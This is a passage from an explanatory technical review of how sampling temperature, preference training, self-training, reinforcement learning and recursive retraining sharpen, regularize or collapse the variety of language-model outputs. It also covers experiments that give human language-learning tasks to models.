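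At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. They exceeded the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.001, the weaker of these two models chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23%. The average gain per move was about two percentage points in the estimated chance of winning, but in some positions it was more than five. This fits the idea that the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

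The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because stronger players vary less, which leaves fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove. Moves in frequently occurring positions did vary less in the games of the higher-rated groups. This gives the explanation some support, but most positions after the sixteenth move occur only once, so the comparison leaves out much of the middle of the game.

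A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most voters share. If three of five players fall for the same trap, a model that imitates them falls for it 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost every time at a temperature near zero. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is different from finding solutions that no human expert could have devised.

### Classifiers that exaggerate their data

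Image classifiers can also show a harmful version of the same effect. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained a model to label who was doing what in photographs. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training images, but the model labelled 84% of the cooks in new images as women.

A model can do this even if its probabilities are accurate, because a classifier normally reports only the most likely label. Suppose 67% of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, and a person's sex is obvious in half of the photographs and impossible to see in the rest. The classifier labels the clear half correctly, as 67% women. Its best guess for every unclear photograph is "woman", so it labels about 84% of all the cooks as women. The real model's errors were surely less tidy, but the classifier in this example is maximizing, as in the game with the lights. Zhao and colleagues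 reduced the exaggeration without retraining the model, by constraining its predictions to stay near the proportions in the training set.

In *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), Wang and Russakovsky corrected the 2017 measure of bias amplification, which ignored how common each group was overall. If 70% of the people in a dataset are men, an activity whose participants are 60% male is skewed towards women, but the 2017 measure would count it as skewed towards men. That measure also combined two different errors, guessing a person's sex from the activity and guessing the activity from the person's sex, so a single score could hide what a classifier was getting wrong.

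### The optimum of preference training

Preference training can sharpen a model much more than ordinary sampling does. Suppose that a model must choose between responses A and B, that a share p of raters prefer A, and that the model chose A with probability s before this training. The usual reward model gives each response a score, and assumes that the difference between the two scores, d, determines how raters choose:

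p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so d = ln(p/(1 − p))

Training then looks for the new probability of A, q, that gives the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model, which researchers call the reference model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two responses, training maximizes:

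q × d − β × [ q ln(q/s) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s)) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) + d/β. Substituting for d and removing the logarithms:

q/(1 − q) = s/(1 − s) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The new odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. DPO has the same optimum. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an equivalent formula and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal model would choose A if the reference model chose A half the time.

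| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If the reference model chooses both options equally often, β acts like a temperature applied to the raters' preferences. If it favors one option, training may not make the model's output sharper. For example, if the reference model chose A only 10% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A, training with a β of 0.1 raises A's share to 86%. A is now the majority choice, but the output is slightly less predictable than before. Preference training therefore exaggerates what the raters prefer, which may differ from what the model already did most often.

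Researchers disagree about which part of this objective causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and describes the penalty as only opposing it. The formula supports the second view in one respect: with no penalty, even a 51% majority becomes 100%, so the penalty can't be what creates the pressure. But raising β to preserve the minority's share also ties the model more closely to whatever the reference model did, which is the main problem Slocum and colleagues set out to fix.

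### Two remedies and their costs

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. They attribute this to the reference model. Even if β is 1, the trained model matches the raters' preferences only if the reference model gave all the responses equal probability. If the reference model almost never produced a response, the trained model will almost never produce it either, however many raters like it.

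Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for unpredictability. At the optimum, the model gives each response exactly the probability that the reward model implies. Used alone, the new objective made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce gibberish, because most strings of tokens are meaningless and the objective no longer kept the model close to normal text. The researchers therefore applied it only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference model.

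This version brought the trained models closer to the reward model's preferences. The average mismatch, which Xiao and colleagues also measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The text became slightly less fluent by a standard measure. Despite the closer match, it also became less varied, with the entropy of Llama's output falling from 1.05 to 0.79.

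The standard models in these experiments differed little from their reference models, so much of the mismatch probably existed before preference training. For most pairs of responses, the Llama reference model already gave one response nearly all of the probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this may be because the responses differ in length. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one, regardless of quality.

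Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty in two. One part, still controlled by β, keeps the model close to the reference, and the other, controlled by a new number α, rewards variety. The trained model's odds are the reference odds to the power β/α, multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/α. When α equals β, this is ordinary preference training. When α is 1, the raters' odds are unchanged, so an 80% majority stays at 80% if the reference model favors neither answer.

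In one test, the researchers requested a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. A model trained with DPO often gave the doctor the same name. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but filled some of them with fragments of computer code and made-up words. The new method produced varied stories that stayed readable. An operator can't always undo the effects of training by raising the temperature, because in token-by-token sampling this also makes nonsense more likely.

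The new method lowered first-try accuracy on the easiest grade-school arithmetic problems from 34% to 24%. On the hardest ones, a model trained with it solved 58% within 128 tries, compared with 49% for a model trained with DPO. This advantage on hard problems depended on the sampler. With a sampler that removes very unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard arithmetic problems, though the new method still did best on a more advanced set.

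The best setting on those arithmetic problems was a β of 0.1 with α only 10% larger. In theory, that change hardly matters, since an 80% majority would still end up above 99.99%. In practice it had a large effect, which is one sign that trained models are not at the optimum.

Among 128 attempts at a problem, only 30% to 40% of the solutions repeated an earlier one, so these models were still far from giving one fixed answer. The formula also assumes that training runs to completion, but developers often stop early to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that the penalty in DPO holds only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the model during training. A partly trained model could therefore also stray further than the formula suggests. The formula is a good guide to which response will gain, but not to how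 much a particular model will change.

### Training a model on its own best answers

A model can also sharpen itself without any raters. In the simplest scheme that Huang and colleagues analyze, the model writes N answers to each question, a program keeps the one the model gives the highest probability, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept answers. If the model gives two possible answers 60% and 40% of the time, the rarer one is kept only when all N tries produce it. That happens 16% of the time with two tries and 1% with five.

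The other scheme they study is reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of the model's own probability as the reward. Its optimum raises the probability of every response to the power 1 + 1/β. With a β of 0.1, a 60/40 split between two responses becomes about 99/1. This is the same as sampling whole responses at a temperature of 1/11, except that the change is in the model's parameters.

Both schemes can improve a model's answers without adding information to the model. Huang and colleagues argue that this is possible because models are often better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. In Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, correct answers to mathematics problems tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat always choosing the most likely next token. Fine-tuning on answers chosen this way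 also improved results on the models and tasks where the researchers tried it.

The method can only choose among answers the model produces. A correct answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 tries. If the most probable answer is wrong, the model becomes more likely to give it.

A related method rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. A model can maximize this reward by always giving the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes excluding the final answer from the text that training adjusts, so that the model can become more consistent only by changing its reasoning.

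### What reinforcement learning adds

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a model's answer, so developers don't need raters or the model's own confidence to judge it. Many reasoning models learn this way, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models anything new or mainly sharpens what they could already do.

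*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

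Sharpening can produce this reversal. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 20% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the chance of solving the hard problem at least once falls from 99% to 23%.

The reward doesn't require this loss of variety. If training includes a KL penalty, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so common and rare correct answers keep their relative shares. Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers gets the same reward, so the model can lose the rarer ones without lowering its reward.

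Training can remove variety very fast. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch in order to know everything in the training data. The data included worked solutions in several formats, some in computer code and others in ordinary language. During reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, the models quickly settled on one format and almost abandoned the others, typically within one pass through the problems. Making the penalty for departing from the pretrained model ten times as strong preserved some of the variety, with about the same accuracy on a single attempt.

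The models sometimes settled on a format that had not been their most common. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and ended up using the second. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, the model settled on the first instead. Its solutions in that format had been less accurate than those in the second, and its overall accuracy fell. A larger model settled on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. Some of these models therefore regularized without sharpening, like the children who adopted the less common determiner.

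A more direct test is to sharpen the original model and measure how much of the gain from reinforcement learning this reproduces. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a sampler that approximates raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the sampler reproduced 18% to 27% of the gain for three models, but it gave no consistent gain on harder competition problems.

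They then had the original model write its own solutions, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. This replaced only about 4% of tokens but reproduced 90.5% of the gain on 120 competition problems. Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone reproduced 35% of the gain.

At each of those replaced tokens, the trained model's most likely token was by definition different from the original model's, so lowering the original model's temperature would only have made the trained model's choice less likely relative to the original's. This is good evidence that sharpening is only part of what reinforcement learning did here. It doesn't show that the trained model could do things the original never could, since the original still matched it when both had 256 attempts. The sharpening test may also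 have been somewhat unfair, because the sampler often ran out of space or got stuck repeating text on long solutions.

Replacing those few tokens also kept more variety. In 16 solutions to a problem, the original model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model about 61%, although the combination had to run both models at every step. The trained model could therefore have kept much of the variety it lost without becoming less accurate.

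Other work from 2026 argues that reinforcement learning can do more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into complex ones that the original model lacked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* notes that a model learns nothing in standard training from problems it never solves, and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can extend the model's abilities. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore apply to particular training methods, and they suggest that more training, or training with more interaction, might produce different results.

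### Error or disagreement

Suppose raters choose response A over response B in 60% of comparisons. This could be because every rater would prefer A on reflection but chooses carelessly, or because 60% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. A model that always produces A serves every rater in the first case but ignores 40% of them in the second. The training objective depends only on the 60% figure, so it is the same in both cases.

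Slocum and colleagues see a benefit in the first case, where exaggerating the majority removes noise, as a vote does. In one of the paper's datasets, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and the paper cites work that attributes much of this disagreement to chance. The chess models and the gains from self-training show that the benefit can be large when variation consists of scattered mistakes.

For the second case, Xiao and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage and the rest split 20%, 15% and 10% among three other policies. If the reference model gives all four policies equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal model would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. The other answers are not mistakes that a vote should remove. The proportions can also be useful, for example to a restaurant chain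 that wants to know how many customers would prefer a vegan dish to a spicy meat one.

Some variation comes from choices that most people don't care about, such as which of two synonyms to use or what to call the doctor in a story, and not from error or disagreement. If a model always makes the same choice, this doesn't harm any single response, but it makes a large number of responses monotonous.

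Developers could often distinguish error from disagreement by asking the same raters twice. Raters who choose A 60% of the time at random would repeat their answer only 52% of the time, while raters with firm opinions would nearly always repeat it. Knowing who gave each answer would also help. Disagreement between groups is conditioned variation, because the group predicts the choice, but it looks unconditioned once the developer pools the answers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that developers can't identify different types of rater from comparisons between two responses, and need rankings of at least three.

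A model that always gives the same response can still show disagreement, because one response can describe several views. In a sample from Slocum and colleagues, their DPO-trained model considers whether class divides people more than nationality and discusses the importance of both. A survey that records only agreement or disagreement would not capture this.

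## Language models given the human experiments

Training and sampling explain much of why models make patterns more regular, but not what a trained model does with a variable pattern that is new to it. To find out, researchers give models tasks that psychologists designed for people. They put an invented language or the results of coin flips into the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Adapting to examples in a prompt is called in-context learning.

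### Plurals for new nouns

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, turned the plural experiment by Schuler and colleagues into text for two OpenAI models. In the original, children added "ka" to most new nouns when the language had four exceptions, but to few when it had six. Adults stayed closer to the frequencies they had heard. In the text version, 13 short paragraphs about people who owned one or several of the invented objects replaced the pictures. The models then filled in the blanks in sentences about six new nouns.

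| Share of plurals with "ka" | Four exceptions | Six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| In the lessons | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| New nouns, adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| New nouns, o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| New nouns, GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Although o3-mini's averages resemble probability matching, it used "ka" for every new noun in some runs and hardly at all in others. Ma and Xu count this split as a sign of matching because adults showed it too. But an average close to the input does not prove that individual runs matched it, just as it did not for the children who learned Sillyspeak.

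When the researchers asked o3-mini afterwards how it had decided, it identified "ka" as the regular ending in 10 of the 15 runs with four exceptions (67%) and 7 of the 15 with six (47%). These shares are close to its average use of "ka". With six exceptions, the model also tended to use "ka" more in the runs where it identified it as the regular ending. The averages may therefore mostly reflect how often the model found a rule.

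Fifteen runs are also too few to show that the number of exceptions made no difference to o3-mini. Its use of "ka" fell by 19 points between the two versions, more than the adults' did, but the drop was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret because Ma and Xu set its temperature to 0. At that setting, a model that gave "ka" a probability of 40% would always answer "ka" if three other endings had 20% each, but never if one other ending had 60%. The percentages therefore show how often "ka" was GPT-4o's top choice, not the probability the model gave it. The 15 runs were three orderings of the paragraphs, each repeated five times, and repeats at temperature 0 should be nearly identical. The evidence is thus closer to three independent runs per version than to 15, which makes the reported significance of the drop from 41.7% to 5.0% doubtful.

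The same two models resembled adults on the plural task but behaved very differently from people on a similar task in another of Ma and Xu's experiments. People and models read 24 sentences in an invented grammar, then judged whether 96 others were correct. People quickly learned the basic word order and improved with practice, but neither model improved. GPT-4o accepted only about 60% of the correct sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything. In many runs, o3-mini's output described comparing each sentence with the ones it had read and rejecting any that differed.

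GPT-4o and o3-mini date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models might do better or worse. Some later tests are simpler and measure whether a model can produce two answers in proportions the prompt specifies. *Failure to Mix* (2025), which ran some prompts 1,000 times, reports that models struggle to do this. All but one of the models it tested also favoured the answer "1" over "0".

In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played a game in which each player picks one of two letters and one player wins if the letters match. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked whichever letter the prompt listed first 61% to 67% of the time. When the prompt instead stated how often to pick each letter, they picked the first one 48% to 50% of the time. Each of these percentages comes from only 60 replies, so 61% could be chance, but a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, picked the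 first letter in 82% of 912 replies. An experimenter who always listed two word endings in the same order could easily mistake this bias for regularization.

### Reading a model's expectations from a chain

Researchers also build transmission chains from prompts, using the model's answer to one prompt to create the next. The convergence theorem shows that a chain of Bayesian learners who sample from their beliefs comes to reflect their prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* uses this result to infer GPT-4's priors without prompting for them directly.

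In one task, GPT-4 read how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and predicted the number of heads in another 100. A program then generated ten new flips from a coin whose chance of heads matched the prediction, and GPT-4 made another prediction. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1, starting from coins that came up heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Most chains ended with predictions of nearly all heads or nearly all tails.

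Zhu and Griffiths describe this as a match with human priors, but they compare it with human chains in which people named objects. When Reali and Griffiths gave people coins, nine of the ten chains moved towards an even split. GPT-4 treated coins much as people treat words, so the result doesn't show that it shares people's expectations about coins.

The model may not have had strong expectations. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains* points out that a model could produce the same pattern by copying the proportion it had just read. After six heads in ten, such a model always predicts 60 in 100. The only randomness comes from the experimenter's program, which generates the next ten flips, but this is enough to make the chain drift to all heads or all tails, as a chain of perfect matchers would. With ten flips per step and the same starting coins, about two thirds of such chains would be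 stuck at one extreme by the twelfth answer.

The two explanations make different predictions about the starting point. If a model samples from its beliefs, its chains should end up with the same distribution wherever they begin. If it copies proportions, chains that start at 70% heads should end at all heads 70% of the time. Six models gave a variety of results:

- GPT-4o-mini's chains depended on the starting point in almost exactly the way copying predicts.
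- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around an even split from every start, as most of the human coin chains did.
- Llama 3.1 70B also settled on one distribution, but with most predictions at the low end.
- GPT-4o ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, so chains could escape from one extreme but not the other. The small model Gemma 2 2B showed the reverse pattern.

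The study did not retest the original GPT-4, so copying is only a possible explanation of its chains. But a U-shaped result from a single set of starting points isn't enough to identify a prior.

The method is more convincing for questions where copying would give a silly answer. In another of Zhu and Griffiths's tasks, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. The program then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction for the next prompt. Someone who used only the data would predict that a man of 40 will die at 40, because a lifespan of 40 makes meeting him at that age most likely. None of the six models in the later study did this, and each reached much the same distribution from different starting points.

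GPT-4's most common answers also matched people's for lifespans, film earnings, baking times and three other quantities, though the researchers could compare the distributions only by eye. The distributions for pharaohs' reigns differed because people tend to guess too high, while GPT-4 was more accurate.

### When a chain amplifies a bias

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues show that if all the learners in a chain share a prior and each adopts the most probable hypothesis, the learners eventually become certain of a single hypothesis. It is the one the prior favours most, or at least more than similar alternatives. This prediction is stronger than convergence to the prior. If someone filters what passes between generations, the learners settle on the hypothesis that the prior favours most among those the filter allows.

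The result depends on learners choosing the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling from their beliefs. Ren and colleagues argue that language models effectively do this too, selecting the most likely rule behind the examples in a prompt and then generating from it. This is a good approximation when the examples leave little doubt about the rule. But a model that assigns 60% probability to one rule and 40% to another, sampled at a temperature of 1, will follow the second rule 40% of the time.

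Even learners who always choose may not end up certain. In the earlier example with two languages, the less favoured language kept a 5% share because speakers sometimes made errors. The proposition is therefore best read as describing a tendency, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given model shows it.

The first experiments gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral a puzzle about which of five objects turn on a light. A rule labels each object "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there are 243 (3⁵) possible rules. A model read some examples, wrote down a rule and generated new examples from it. The next copy of the model received only those new examples. As the chains continued, the entropy of the models' probability distributions over rules fell almost to zero, and fell faster at lower temperatures. By itself this is weak evidence of an amplified prior, because examples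 generated from a rule naturally favor that rule.

In a better test, the researchers introduced a bias deliberately to see whether it would grow. They renamed one object "screen" and added the irrelevant instruction "Turn off the screen after the experiment." They varied the prompts to create six strengths of bias towards labelling the screen "off". The probability of that label rose over the generations, and rose faster when the bias was stronger. When the examples provided little evidence against the label, it became almost certain in five of the six versions.

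The chains also made more mistakes when nothing checked their rules. In another version of the puzzle, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the original eight examples, depending on the model. This rose to between 6.5 and 7.7 when a program tested each rule against those examples and the model could revise it. The planted label appeared in 70% to 90% of the final rules from two versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, but in only 20% of Mixtral's, so not every model amplified the bias. The check didn't remove the bias, because rules with the planted label also fitted the original examples. The bias became slightly more common in most of the models.

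In a second task, a model read 20 acronyms with their expansions and invented 20 more, which became the next prompt. Models tend to produce common words, so the researchers tracked how many acronyms spelled one. The share rose to 94% in the final set when four of the first 20 acronyms spelled common words, and to 44% when only two did. Unlike repeated sampling at a low temperature, a chain like this can overturn the majority in its starting data if the model is biased toward the minority. Passing on only the uncommon acronyms kept the share of common words between 22% and 50%.

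In a final experiment, Ren and colleagues did change a model's parameters, by repeatedly training Llama-2-7B with DPO on its own responses while another model judged which were more helpful. The responses grew longer from round to round. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, though too strong a preference for brevity made the answers worse. Since models that judge responses often favour long ones, the growth looks more like an effect of the judge's selection than the gradual emergence of Llama's own prior.

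### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested how ordinary text changes as it passes along a chain. The chains started with 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts. Six models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and each output became the input for the next step. Each combination of model, task and text had five chains of 50 steps, for a total of 1,800 chains. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was.

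Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. How the other properties changed depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The first step was often a poor predictor of later ones. For example, when taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic writing than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but by the ninth step, Llama's writing was much less toxic.

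To measure the pull towards particular values, which they call attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each property at the end of a chain to its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

The attractor lies at I/(1 − s), the value that the line leaves unchanged, and its strength is 1 − s. If texts that start with difficulty scores of 10 and 20 end at 14 and 16, the slope s is 0.2 and the intercept I is 12. The attractor then lies at 15 and has a strength of 0.8.

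Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. A narrow instruction can keep a text close to the original, which limits how far such chains can reveal a bias. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors. A comparison of two models before and after instruction fine-tuning suggested that this training strengthens the attractors for toxicity and weakens those for difficulty.

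Strength measures how little a chain's final text depends on its first, which isn't the same as how alike the final texts become. If the final texts varied widely and were unrelated to the first ones, the slope would be zero and the strength would be 1, the highest possible. In one of the study's odder results, raising Llama 3 8B's temperature strengthened the attractors when the model rephrased texts or took inspiration from them. More random wording could raise the measured strength by erasing the starting text faster, without drawing the outputs together. A single line also fits poorly where texts split into two groups, as they did for positivity with both Llama models. The evidence that texts became alike is much better for toxicity, because the texts themselves clustered near zero.

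In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence, or translate it into another language and back. Some chains eventually cycled through a small set of sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. Variety could rise or fall depending on the temperature and the starting sentence.

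### From 92% to 99.8% in ten generations

In a simulation from November 2026, a language model seems to have done something closer to what Simon did, turning a common pattern into a near-rule. Ring (2026), in *The Min-Max theory of language behavior*, used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to compare sentences with the subject before the verb and sentences with the verb first. In the first generation, GPT-2 gave subject-first order a share of 92%. Verb-first order had fallen below 1% by the fifth generation, and subject-first order had reached 99.8% by the tenth. Ring calls this a regularization cascade.

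According to the paper, generations are linked by "proportional allocation", meaning each generation's text contains the two orders in the proportions that the previous generation favoured. Ring says that this loop continually amplified the dominant order. The loop can't do that by itself, because copying a 92/8 split produces another 92/8 split. Drift could take a particular chain to either order, but it wouldn't raise the average over many chains. GPT-2's bias toward English word order doesn't explain the rise either, because under the convergence theorem a prior of 92% would keep the chain at 92%.

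Some other step must therefore have sharpened the proportions. The paper also includes an equation for how the share of subject-first order, x, changes over time:

dx/dt = k × x(1 − x)

Here k is the advantage of subject-first order, which Ring calculates from the length and informativeness of nouns and verbs. If k is constant, the odds of subject-first order are multiplied by eᵏ in every generation. So x approaches 100% if k is positive, however small, and zero if k is negative. A simulation that followed this equation would regularize completely, regardless of what GPT-2 had learned.

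Going from 92% to 99.8% raises the odds from 11.5:1 to 499:1, a factor of about 1.5 per step over nine steps. At that rate verb-first order would still have a 1.6% share in the fifth generation, but Ring reports less than 1%, so the simulation doesn't follow the equation with a constant k either. The copying rule accounts for none of the 7.8-point rise, while the equation would produce all of it, so we can't tell how much is due to GPT-2 without knowing which step increased the majority.

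The strength of GPT-2's preference for subject-first order is also in some doubt. Ring writes that subject-first order kept an advantage of about 4.82 bits regardless of word length, which corresponds to odds of 28 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. But a table for the same experiment lists margins between 0.02 and 1.28, with verb-first order ahead when the noun was extremely long.

In later experiments, Ring trained tiny models from scratch in each generation, and their preference for subject-first order stayed between 49% and 52.4%. These models had no large majority to exaggerate, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-2's earlier training caused the cascade. A fairer comparison would start untrained models at 92% as well.

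### Similar output and similar causes

Even when a model's output resembles people's, the cause may be different. People seem to regularize partly because they have trouble retrieving rarer forms while speaking. A model with the whole lesson in its prompt still has every example available when it answers, although models tend to use the beginning and end of a long prompt better than the middle.

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in the same communication game. Fifteen pairs of people, 15 pairs of a person and Llama 3 70B, and pairs of Llama models learned random words for 15 pictures, then used them to identify pictures to each other. All three kinds of pair could communicate. The Llama pairs' languages had less variation and more often used the same word for different pictures. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to the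 human ones. However, Llama was set to always produce its most likely answer, which may explain some of the missing variety.

Experiments would be more informative if they changed a factor known to affect people and checked whether it affects models in the same way. For instance, adults regularize more when they track six objects instead of one, or when they believe they are talking to a person. If neither change affected models, a match between their averages and people's would be weak evidence that both regularize for the same reasons.

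Similar difficulties have arisen in a dispute about "impossible languages", which break principles that linguists think all human languages share. Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on English and on scrambled or reversed versions of it, and found that the model learned real English more easily. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the test to nine languages. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In seven of the nine languages, it did no better on real text than on fully reversed text. Yet *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that reversal had the largest effect of all the changes tested on GPT-2 trained on English. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training settings and in how they divided text into tokens may have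 affected their results.

Other tests measure which rule a learner extends to new sentences when its examples fit several. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) reports that models resemble people in this respect. Ease of learning may be a poor test of whether models learn as people do, because people can learn impossible languages too. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), whose authors include some of Kallini's coauthors, cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment for its finding that the two versions engaged different brain regions.

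## Models retrained on the text of earlier models

When a developer trains a new model on another model's text, the effects stay in the new model's parameters, whereas an invented language in a prompt affects a model only while the prompt is in its context.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem famous with the experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. Over nine generations, sentences to which the first model assigned high probability became more common, but the models also began to produce text that the first one would never have written. In the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had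 tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for what happens when models are repeatedly retrained on earlier models' text. Rare content disappears first. Later the output stops resembling the original text and often varies very little. Chance alone can start the process. If something appears on average once in each generation's text, there is a 37% chance that the next generation's text won't contain it.

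The models generated text with beam search, which probably contributed too. Beam search tracks several possible continuations and outputs the most probable one it finds, so it comes close to maximizing. The models got only slightly worse when each generation's training data kept a random tenth of the original text.

### Keeping the original text

Developers don't normally throw away their old text when new text appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of chain, one in which each model's output replaced the previous training text and one in which it was added to all the earlier text. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the loss of a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters on stories outside its training text (lower is better).

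| Model and training text | Sampled at temperature 1.0 | Sampled at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First model, original stories | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Fourth model, all text so far | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Fourth model, latest text only | 2.39 | 5.82 |
| Tenth model, latest text only | 2.91 | 9.85 |

Replacing the text made the models worse, and far worse at the low temperature. Adding to it did no harm at either temperature. The slight improvement with added text may only reflect longer training, because the fourth model's accumulated text was four times as large. But size doesn't explain the whole difference between replacing and adding, because a fourth model trained on just as much of its predecessor's text still had a loss of 2.18.

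GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the original text in this experiment came from models. The fixed source therefore protected the later models even though humans didn't write it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that a model that learns only from synthetic text need not collapse if the model that wrote the text learned from stable sources.

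Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain their result with linear regression, where each new fit adds a random error of the same typical size. If each generation's data replaces the last, the errors add up, and after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times that of the first. If the data accumulates, the kth generation's data makes up only 1/k of the total when it arrives. Its error shrinks by the same factor and adds 1/k² to the squared error, so the total after n generations, relative to the first, is:

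1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The argument works because random errors in different generations partly cancel, but sharpening pushes every generation in the same direction. Accumulating text therefore slows sharpening but doesn't stop it. When each model learns only from the previous model's text, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the common form's share from 60% to 98% in ten generations. If each model instead learns from the original text plus an equal amount from every earlier model, the tenth model produces the common form 69% of the time and the hundredth about 80%.

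A model's average loss can also stay low while its output becomes less varied, since its estimate of a split can be off by several percentage points with almost no increase in loss. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating the data preserved major differences, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details like glasses and accessories.

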